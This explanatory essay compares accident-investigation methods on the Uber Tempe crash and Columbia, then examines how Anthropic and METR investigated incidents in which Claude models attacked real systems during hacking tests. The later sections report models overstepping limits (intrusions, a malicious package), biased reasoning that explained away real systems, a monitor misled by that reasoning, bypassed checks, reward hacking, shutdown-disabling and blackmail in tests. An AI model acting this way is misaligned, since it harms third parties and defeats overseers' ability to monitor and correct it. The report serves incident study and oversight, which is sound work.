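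A few people can do this in an hour, and in this case they would reach a useful answer. But the method follows a single path and stops where the team runs out of knowledge or patience. If they had started with "the software didn't brake", they would have traced the failure through the late recognition of the emergency and the discarded tracking history to a design that ignored jaywalkers. Neither chain contains the other, and neither reaches Arizona's role.

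**Fault tree.** An engineer puts the harm at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An "and" gate means that every condition below it has to hold, and an "or" gate means that one is enough. In a simple tree for Tempe, the collision sits above an "and" gate with four branches:

- Herzberg is in the car's path.
- Uber's software does not brake in time.
- The operator does not brake or steer in time.
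- Volvo's emergency braking is off.

Removing any one of these would have prevented the crash, so each passes the but-for test, and the tree shows that Uber had several chances to prevent it. Investigators can also test individual branches. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

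A tree can also show that an appealing fix would have achieved little. Uber could have removed the one-second pause and let the car brake even when braking could only make the impact less severe. With no other changes, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at about 43 mph, and could increase braking by at most 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have lost only ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph. The pause was a poor design choice, but the late recognition contributed more to the severity of the crash.

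Building such a tree might take an engineer a few days once someone has decoded the data. The tree works best for events that either happen or don't. A factor like "inadequate safety culture" doesn't fit naturally, so the analysis tends to stop at parts, software and individual actions.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed **AcciMap** to include the role of higher-level organizations in an accident. The analyst sorts the contributing factors by level, from government down to the physical surroundings, and draws arrows to show which factors influenced others.

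| Level | Factors in the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | NHTSA's safety self-assessments are voluntary; Arizona requires no application for tests with an operator |
| Company management | No safety division; a switch to one operator per car, which lets Uber run more cars |
| Operational and technical management | Rare checks of operator videos; Volvo's emergency braking disabled; no provision for jaywalkers |
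| People and processes on the night | The operator watches her phone; the software keeps relabeling Herzberg; Herzberg crosses while impaired |
| Equipment and surroundings | A brick pattern on the median that looks like a footpath; the nearest crosswalk 380 feet away |

One chain of arrows starts with Uber's wish to have more cars on the road, leads to the decision to remove the second operator, and ends with nobody in the car to notice that the remaining operator was distracted. The map can also include the brick pattern, which the NTSB described but did not list as a contributing factor. An AcciMap takes longer to make than a fault tree because someone has to read policies and interview managers. Its weakness is that analysts can easily add arrows that are hard to test. The map does not show how much the crash depended on any one influence, and two analysts may well draw different maps.

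**STAMP and CAST.** Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. In her accident model, STAMP, a controller can be a person, a program, a company or a regulator. Each controller directs something below it, receives feedback and acts on its picture of the situation. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, which it can be even if no part has broken. CAST is her procedure for applying the model to an accident. The analyst draws the control structure, then asks what each controller was responsible for, what it did, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.

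In the Tempe crash, the feedback that could have corrected false assumptions was missing or unused at every level. Uber had designed the software to leave the hardest emergencies to the operator, but she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had come to rely on the software. It gave her no warning when the one-second pause began. Uber's managers relied on a rule against phones and did not look at the footage that would have shown operators breaking it. Arizona's officials had no application to review.

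That finding suggests a different repair from telling the operator to pay attention. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. CAST probably takes the most work of the four methods, because the analyst has to find out what people believed as well as what they did. It does not rank the causes, and it covers only the control structure the analyst chose to draw. In the Tempe investigation, though, gathering the facts must have taken far more time than any of these analyses would have.

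### Investigators find what they look for

Four methods applied to the same facts give four different lists of causes. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009) and found that all eight relied on what they call a complex linear model, in which causes combine along paths that lead to the accident. They concluded that the causes an investigation identifies reflect the assumptions of its model. Those causes tend to become the problems that people fix, so a narrow model also limits the repairs.

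Their evidence came from manuals, which investigators may not follow. But Cedergren and Petersen (2011) made a similar point about when investigators stop in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, a comparison of national accident boards. Investigators can always look for one more cause, so any stopping point is partly arbitrary. Their assumptions about how accidents happen, which they often leave unstated, largely determine which causes they emphasize. Adopting a newer method doesn't by itself solve this problem. An article in a process-safety bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) includes STAMP among the methods whose underlying models users rarely recognize.

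Factors other than method can also bias an investigation. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2010) examines what besides the causes of an accident influences which remedies investigators recommend. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) looks at organizations with excellent safety records, such as air traffic services, and notes that everyday work pressures affect even advanced methods there. It proposes a way for investigators to search for their own blind spots.

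An easy precaution is to use two methods that stop at different points in the causal chain. A fault tree and an AcciMap of the Tempe crash would together cover the braking limits and Arizona's rules. It also helps if investigators report which accident model they used and why they stopped where they did, because readers can then distinguish factors the investigators ruled out from those they never considered.

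### Columbia and organizational causes

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The independent board that investigated published its report less than seven months later. Its investigation is well known for giving as much attention to the organization behind the accident as to the physical cause.

The physical cause of the Columbia accident was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged edge. Cameras had filmed the strike, so investigators could consider it as a cause from the start, but many people at NASA doubted that something so light could break the wing's heat-resistant panels. To test this, the board had engineers fire foam at a real panel, and in July 2003 one shot knocked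 a hole in it about 16 inches across.

The board also asked why NASA had kept flying when foam had come off on many earlier missions, and why managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. It found that NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter because none had yet destroyed a shuttle, that schedule and budget pressure had reduced safety margins, and that engineers' doubts did not reach the people who made decisions. The board believed these conditions had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

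The Columbia board also made some recommendations before it finished investigating. In April 2003, before the decisive foam test, it recommended that NASA thoroughly inspect the wing panels of the remaining shuttles and arrange for routine pictures of every shuttle in orbit. Both measures made sense whether or not the foam turned out to be the cause. The board's recommendations for changing NASA's organization needed much more evidence and came in the final report.

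### Objections to the board model

Critics' first complaint is that boards are slow. The Tempe report took 20 months, eight more than ICAO's target for aviation. A second accident can happen in the meantime, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Defenders reply that safety measures don't have to wait for the report. Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test on March 26, 2018. Uber resumed testing that December at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and had removed the one-second pause. NTSB investigators had discussed the safety problems with the company as they found them.

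This reply works better for the company under investigation than for everyone else. When the report came out, other developers could still test in Arizona the way Uber had on the night of the crash. They had no comparable pressure to change, and they waited 20 months for a detailed explanation of what had gone wrong.

The second complaint is that a party supplying the data and experts can influence an investigation without lying, for instance by emphasizing the simulation that makes its product look good. In a 1999 study for the NTSB, RAND, a research organization, warned that many parties also expect to face lawsuits over the same accident, and advised the board to draw more on independent experts. The NTSB responds that no one else has the knowledge, that rival parties watch one another, and that its own staff write the analysis. The Tempe investigation gives this defense some support,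 since Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department all took part and the report was unflattering to two of them. The defense is weaker when one company holds all the evidence and no rival or second record exists to check it against.

Boards also cannot make anyone act. The NTSB wrote to NHTSA on December 11, 2019, that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days", and NHTSA replied on March 6, 2020, just inside that limit. Federal law requires the transportation department to answer such letters, but not to agree with them. The NTSB also testified to the Senate about the crash and its recommendations. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements by the time of the report, 20 months after the death.

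The usual argument against letting a board give orders is that it would become a regulator, and companies would treat its investigators as regulators too. It could also end up investigating the effects of its own rules, whereas in Tempe the NTSB was free to criticize both NHTSA and Arizona. Recommendations alone work fairly often. By the NTSB's count, recipients adopt roughly four in five, though that figure weighs minor changes the same as major ones and can include action that took many years. Limiting a board to recommendations seems reasonable where a regulator exists to act on them, but elsewhere there may be no one to carry them out.

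### How far the model fits AI

Much of the board model applies easily to AI. Boards publish facts before causes, keep safety inquiries separate from lawsuits, and let companies supply expertise without writing the findings. None of these practices depends on the technology. ICAO's broad definition of "contributing factor" may even suit AI agents better than the strict but-for test, because their behavior varies from run to run. The rules on near misses are useful too. ICAO notes that an accident and a "serious incident" differ "only in the result", and it requires an investigation of serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft.

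Air accident boards also depend on conditions that AI lacks. International rules require airliners to carry flight recorders, while AI companies mostly decide what to log and how long to keep it. An aircraft crashes in one place, which settles who leads the investigation, but an AI agent's developer, user and victim may be in three countries. Serious air accidents are also rare enough for a board to spend a year on each. An AI board would have to pick a few cases, probably those involving a new kind of failure or a widely used model.

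The method of analysis also needs adapting. Ezell and colleagues started from the tradition behind the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort causes into organizational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions and unsafe acts. Their three groups (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) describe an agent in much more detail but have no separate category for supervision or regulation. If investigators applied only these groups to Tempe, they would find the discarded tracking history but could easily miss the unwatched videos and Arizona's rules. Adding the upper levels of an AcciMap would cover both.

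The United States has tried the board model on software. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was based partly on the NTSB and began work in the Department of Homeland Security in February 2022. Its part-time members were government officials and security experts from private companies. Unlike the NTSB, it could not subpoena testimony or documents.

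In its best-known review, the board examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. In September 2023, Microsoft said the hackers had probably got the key from a file saved during a system crash. The board questioned the evidence, and in March 2024 Microsoft amended its account to acknowledge that it had not found any such file containing the key. The board's April 2024 report left the theft of the key unexplained, but the board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and criticized Microsoft's security culture. The board had no legal powers and relied on Microsoft's cooperation, yet it prompted the company to correct its published account and identified organizational causes while the technical one remained unknown.

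In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The dismissals left unfinished the board's review of Salt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. The NTSB is much harder to close this way because Congress made it an independent agency by statute in 1974. Several proposals for mandatory independent investigations would require a board for AI, and its designers would have to decide whether to give it a similar legal footing and the power to demand records.

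## How can investigators tell why a model acted as it did?

Even a board that could demand every record would have to work out why a model took a harmful action, and an AI agent's records can support more than one explanation. The AI company Anthropic explained the same events in two different ways within six weeks. On July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests, and called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). On September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the models' behavior misaligned. Between the two reports, Anthropic had begun to test the models' own explanations instead of relying on them.

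### Two accounts of the same intrusions

The intrusions all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an evaluation partner left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking. In seven runs, they attacked real systems. Anthropic found the last incident in the table only after its July disclosure.

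| Model | What it did | How it described its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took and altered user data | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
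| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, and later a real company | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying and failing to abort an impossible task | Part of the exercise | It used up its allotted text |

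In July, Anthropic argued that the false prompt had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. Its evidence was the chain of thought, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic also acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognizing a real system, and that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior. But it was cautiously optimistic that tighter controls around its tests and continued alignment work could overcome this type of risk.

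In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It said the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. It now described two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify an action. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm.

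Anthropic still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause and believed that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but it had changed its mind about the models' part in them. On September 1, its *System Card* (2026) for two newer models had already raised the company's rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents.

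### Searching for other incidents

An explanation based on three incidents may not hold if the search missed others. Anthropic started its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and identified the three incidents by the next day.

Anthropic used AI agents to search because there was a lot of material and little time, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. The transcripts included the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest one in the July account.

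Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but limited check, because the people who designed the search knew what those incidents looked like. Using Claude as the reader also calls for caution. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which uses a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged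 about 50%. The large search did find this incident, so it was less easily misled, but the test shows that a model's written justifications can affect whether anyone notices an incident.

### Reading the chain of thought

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought because it offers reasons they might not have considered. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". According to Anthropic, it then decided that the internet was staged, partly because it did not recognize the issuers of the sites' security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine. When security scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

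Models do not always write down everything that influences them, and a future model might leave things out deliberately. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that current models still seem bad at hiding misbehavior and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and in logs. But he recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input, in case an agent learns to interfere with the systems that record it.

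Even an accurate transcript may do little to separate two explanations. Suppose that an investigator starts with even odds between a mistake and misalignment. A mistaken model would write "I thought it was a simulation" 90% of the time, and a misaligned one would write it 80% of the time, because it makes a convenient excuse. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of a mistake after reading the statement is:

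(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The statement raises the investigator's confidence that the model was mistaken by only three percentage points, since both kinds of model would probably have made it. Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated at 234 of its actions, but the repetition adds very little evidence because the references all came from one run and each new one was partly a continuation of those before it. If they were independent, each would multiply the odds in favor of a mistake by 9/8, and the final odds would be near a trillion to one.

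Anthropic therefore looked for a test that would give different results under the two explanations. It showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled the evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model while it was debating whether the internet was real. It read 31% of the evidence as real, and a separate copy read 66% as real.

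Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the signs of a real system, but something in the run stopped it from doing so. Anthropic attributes this to bias. Part of the difference between the run and the copies may have a more innocent explanation, because the copies saw each result without the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. Some trust in that assurance was reasonable, at least at first.

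### Asking the model follow-up questions

Investigators can also question a model about what it was doing. They cut the transcript off at some point, insert a message from a person, and sample the model's reply, usually many times. The model generates each reply from the transcript, not from a memory of why it acted, so the replies indicate what it would have admitted if someone had interrupted it.

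Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of its replies to Anthropic. The share was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. It also changed abruptly when the system condensed earlier parts of the transcript to save space, falling the first time and jumping to about 40% the second.

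Other results suggest that the replies depended on more than the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged harm 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When investigators asked why it was continuing after it had conceded some chance of harm, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. These answers contradict one another, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed.

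Opus 4.7, by contrast, said that its target was a real company in 89% of replies and that it had authorization in 75%. But when investigators asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model always admitted that it had no authorization.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. The second question to Opus 4.7 also asked what it should do if it could not point to specific permission, which more or less supplied the answer. Anthropic similarly told the research model that it had been explaining away signs of reality and asked whether this was biased. The model agreed at least partly every time. However, models don't always agree, and Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of replies to a similar question about its own transcript. Comparing models on the same question is probably more informative than any single rate.

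### Resampling with edited evidence

Resampling, which Anthropic has used, comes closest to a but-for test. Investigators change one part of the transcript, run the model on it repeatedly, and compare its actions with those in runs from the original version. If the action depended on a belief, adding evidence against that belief should make the action less common.

| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
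| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | It never used its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | It stopped in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the situation was real | It stopped in 100% of runs |
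| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of runs, almost always only to read data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It acted in 0% of runs |

The results for Mythos 5 were the strongest evidence against the July explanation. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the stronger signs increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs.

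If Mythos 5 had simply been indifferent to harm, it should also have ignored the flat statement, but it didn't. It may have interpreted doubtful evidence in whatever way let it continue. Or it may have been willing to act only while it had an excuse, which the statement removed. Resampling alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Permission was the deciding factor for Opus 4.7. Evidence that the model lacked authorization changed its behavior. As Anthropic had expected, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already said it was real. Unprompted, Opus 4.7 raised ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of re-runs.

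A single transcript made an unusual outcome look like a characteristic of the research model. In July, Anthropic noted that the newest of its three models was the one that stopped on recognizing a real company, and said that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

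Anthropic also found what it calls a momentum effect. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. The other two models showed the same pattern. This suggests that the models acted partly out of a tendency to continue whatever they had been doing, which has little to do with beliefs about the internet.

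Edited transcripts have problems of their own. The inserted evidence may look odd to the model, and another model often has to invent the replies from outside systems. Most re-runs also begin partway through, after the model has already started to misbehave. Inserting even a neutral sentence can change the model's behavior. When Anthropic started the research model's reasoning with one, the model stopped in 14% of runs instead of 5.5%, so the effect of any other inserted sentence has to be measured against the 14% rate.

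*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, adds that an edit can change more than the investigator intended or fail to remove a factor completely. Two factors can also hide each other's effects, as the retailer's stopped backup and expired key did.

### Looking at activity inside the model

Interpretability tools work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, whereas the methods so far rely on its words and actions. Anthropic used two such tools. A natural language autoencoder describes in words what an activation seems to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

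With the template lens, Anthropic found slightly stronger signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" when Mythos 5 called the environment simulated than in a matched comparison (11.6% of text positions against 8.2%). At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had written that the environment was simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions included a sign that it was real. No such doubt appeared in the surrounding text.

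These results may mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic regards them as weak evidence. An autoencoder can invent content, and a figure like 44 out of 234 is much stronger evidence if the tool rarely gives the same reading when an environment really is simulated. Some descriptions also have an innocent interpretation. In 103 of 2,430 replies to follow-up questions, the tool repeatedly found signs of rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument for its view at the time, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

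Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since both proved misleading in this investigation. The case for misalignment depends mainly on comparisons in which investigators varied the evidence or the question and counted what changed. Language models did much of the counting, and Anthropic's staff could not check every label. Anthropic points out that a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts absolute rates more than comparisons.

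### Replicating the incidents

A handful of transcripts is too few to estimate how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the same kind of flaw, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. A language model acting as an automated auditor ran each scenario and simulated the tested model's environment.

Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, which Anthropic presents as an improvement. Those rates are lower than Mythos 5's, but the test does not show steady improvement from older models to newer ones, because two older models had lower rates still. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, took such actions in 22% of test runs, and the released Opus 4.6,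 the early version's successor, did so in 21%.

A second set of scenarios involved ordinary programming and data work that the model could not complete without testing or breaking through the boundary of its isolated environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, had the highest rate at 70%. So the behavior also occurs outside hacking exercises, and the ranking of models depends on the scenario.

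The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behavior, and because nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. A deeper problem is that in every harmful run, the model had written that some or all of its surroundings were fake, and it was right, because the runs were simulated. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly believes it is being tested might behave well elsewhere. The July incidents give reason to doubt that, because the models in those incidents mistook real systems for part of an exercise.

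In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the real internet in a capture-the-flag test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth. This kind of behavior can therefore occur even when the internet connection is intended.

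### Looking for a root cause in training

If a model tends to reason in a biased way, the next step is to find out where the tendency came from. Anthropic examined its training data and could not identify a single root cause.

It first measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7, Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, and Mythos 5 about 4. Most older models scored worse than Mythos 5, between roughly 4.5 and 5.9, so a general tendency toward biased reasoning can't by itself explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the others in the capture-the-flag replication.

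Anthropic then looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Milder biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of the episodes it checked, for instance when a model broke a rule and reasoned that the tests would not detect the violation. The rate did not rise during training, though it probably would have if the rewards had encouraged such reasoning. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that the environment was simulated. Many of these episodes were computer-use tasks with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable.

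Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing a few early training exercises from Mythos 5 was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's behavior. The exercises rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version with them and a second without them, and the second version's training also discouraged unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, by an amount within the usual variation, but employees found it much more usable and Anthropic released it.

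An experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with more alignment exercises than the released model had received. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This shows that such training helps, but not how much difference Anthropic's original decision to remove exercises made, because the experiment used a larger set than the one removed.

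Anthropic mainly suspects that reward hacking explains the differences between models in the boundary tests. In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit flaws in a task to get a high score without doing what the designers wanted. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to do this carried out a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models did. This shows that reward hacking can produce such behavior, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

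### Alarming behavior with benign explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a paper on model forensics, lists ten cases in which a model did something alarming and closer investigation found a more benign reason. These cases are a reason not to infer from Anthropic's revision that investigators should always suspect the worse explanation.

In one case, models solving math problems disabled the mechanism that would have switched them off, even when told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and were confused about which came first. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown instruction had priority, the behavior disappeared. It had looked like self-preservation, but a model with a strong drive to preserve itself would presumably have resisted under the clearer instruction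 as well.

Anthropic investigated another case before releasing Claude Opus 4.5. Testers had inserted fake defamatory material about the company into web search results, and the model reported invented results instead. Investigators found that the model had interpreted the material as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. It had been trained to ignore such attacks. Without a closer look, they could easily have mistaken its behavior for deception in its developer's favor.

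An explanation of a model's behavior is not always complete. Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people when faced with deletion. When they removed a line from the prompt that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18% of runs. That line accounted for most of the blackmail, but the remaining rate was still high.

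The essay also outlines a full investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model had to add an automatic check to a programming project and save the change, but existing errors in the code blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks about how much work the repairs would be.

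To test whether the model was avoiding effort, the researchers reduced the number of errors, and the bypass rate fell steadily. They also asked the model what someone else should do in this situation. It never recommended leaving the errors, so it seemed to know what the task required. To find out whether it was also hiding something, they let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. It did not choose a narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong because the model might have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice.

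*Model Incrimination* examines concerning behavior in six test environments. In its approach, investigators form hypotheses from the model's chain of thought, then test them by changing the environment. Nobody can look up a model's true reason for acting, so the standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments.

The ten cases show that a harmful action is weak evidence of intent until someone has tried to explain it in other ways. They don't establish how often alarming behavior is innocent, because they were chosen to make a point. But they give investigators a reason to check for conflicting instructions and impossible tasks first, which takes little effort. Both were relevant to Anthropic's incidents. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty, the model used it in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

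### Between mistake and misalignment

Whether a model's action was misaligned or a mistake depends on what the model knew when it acted. Anthropic's findings fit neither category neatly. It found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and Opus 4.7 usually claimed to have permission. A strict reader could call both cases mistakes. Anthropic uses "misaligned" more broadly, to include a model that could have recognized the danger but reasoned its way past it or never checked. In a person, this would be closer to negligence than intent, and Anthropic calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation negligent.

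The label partly depends on who applies it. The essay lists Claude Mythos Preview among its ten benign cases; the model took overly aggressive actions because it was too driven to complete the user's goals. But Anthropic's September account cites reckless actions by the same model as an earlier and milder form of misalignment.

It may be unclear what it means for a model to know something. According to the essay, Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has pointed out that one part of a network could drive a behavior while another represents disapproval of it. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what counts as a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of itself.

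Outside experts emphasize different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one expert objects that the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorized. Because similar behavior occurred at several developers, he thinks it may be a persistent tendency. Both can be right, since the incidents would not have happened without both the open connection and the models' conduct.

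For repairs, knowing which changes stop the behavior matters more than naming it. The resampling results suggest that Opus 4.7 needed explicit limits on its authority, and that the research model needed a way to give up. Mythos 5 is harder to fix with instructions, because it produced arguments for getting around any instruction short of a flat statement, and a reminder soon lost its effect. The case is therefore stronger for changing its training and adding barriers that do not depend on its judgment.

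### METR's questions for an outside investigation

Anthropic investigated its own models with its own tools and had an interest in the result. Two days before Anthropic's first account, METR had published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents across major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

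METR divides the work into two groups of questions. The first covers the extent and character of the behavior:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or cooperate with other copies of the model?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

The second group of questions concerns root causes. Investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its cause.

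In its September account, Anthropic answers most of the first group of questions. It reports that each run involved a single copy of Claude, with no coordination, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The replications provide some early evidence about what the models might do elsewhere. The account is much weaker on the second group, for which Anthropic offers only a plausible contributing factor and a suspicion about reward hacking.

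According to The Decoder, METR says that researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior to answer these questions independently. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behavior changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR suggests that narrower early investigations could supply basic facts sooner. Outside researchers already had some of this access after the Hugging Face incident, which METR also investigated, when OpenAI gave Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought.

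By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information. Its initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. On November 23, METR's list of updates contained no report on these incidents, although the list leaves out some of METR's publications.

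On November 5, METR published a report on a different question about Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers could not check that material.

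## What did the Hugging Face investigations find at each stage?

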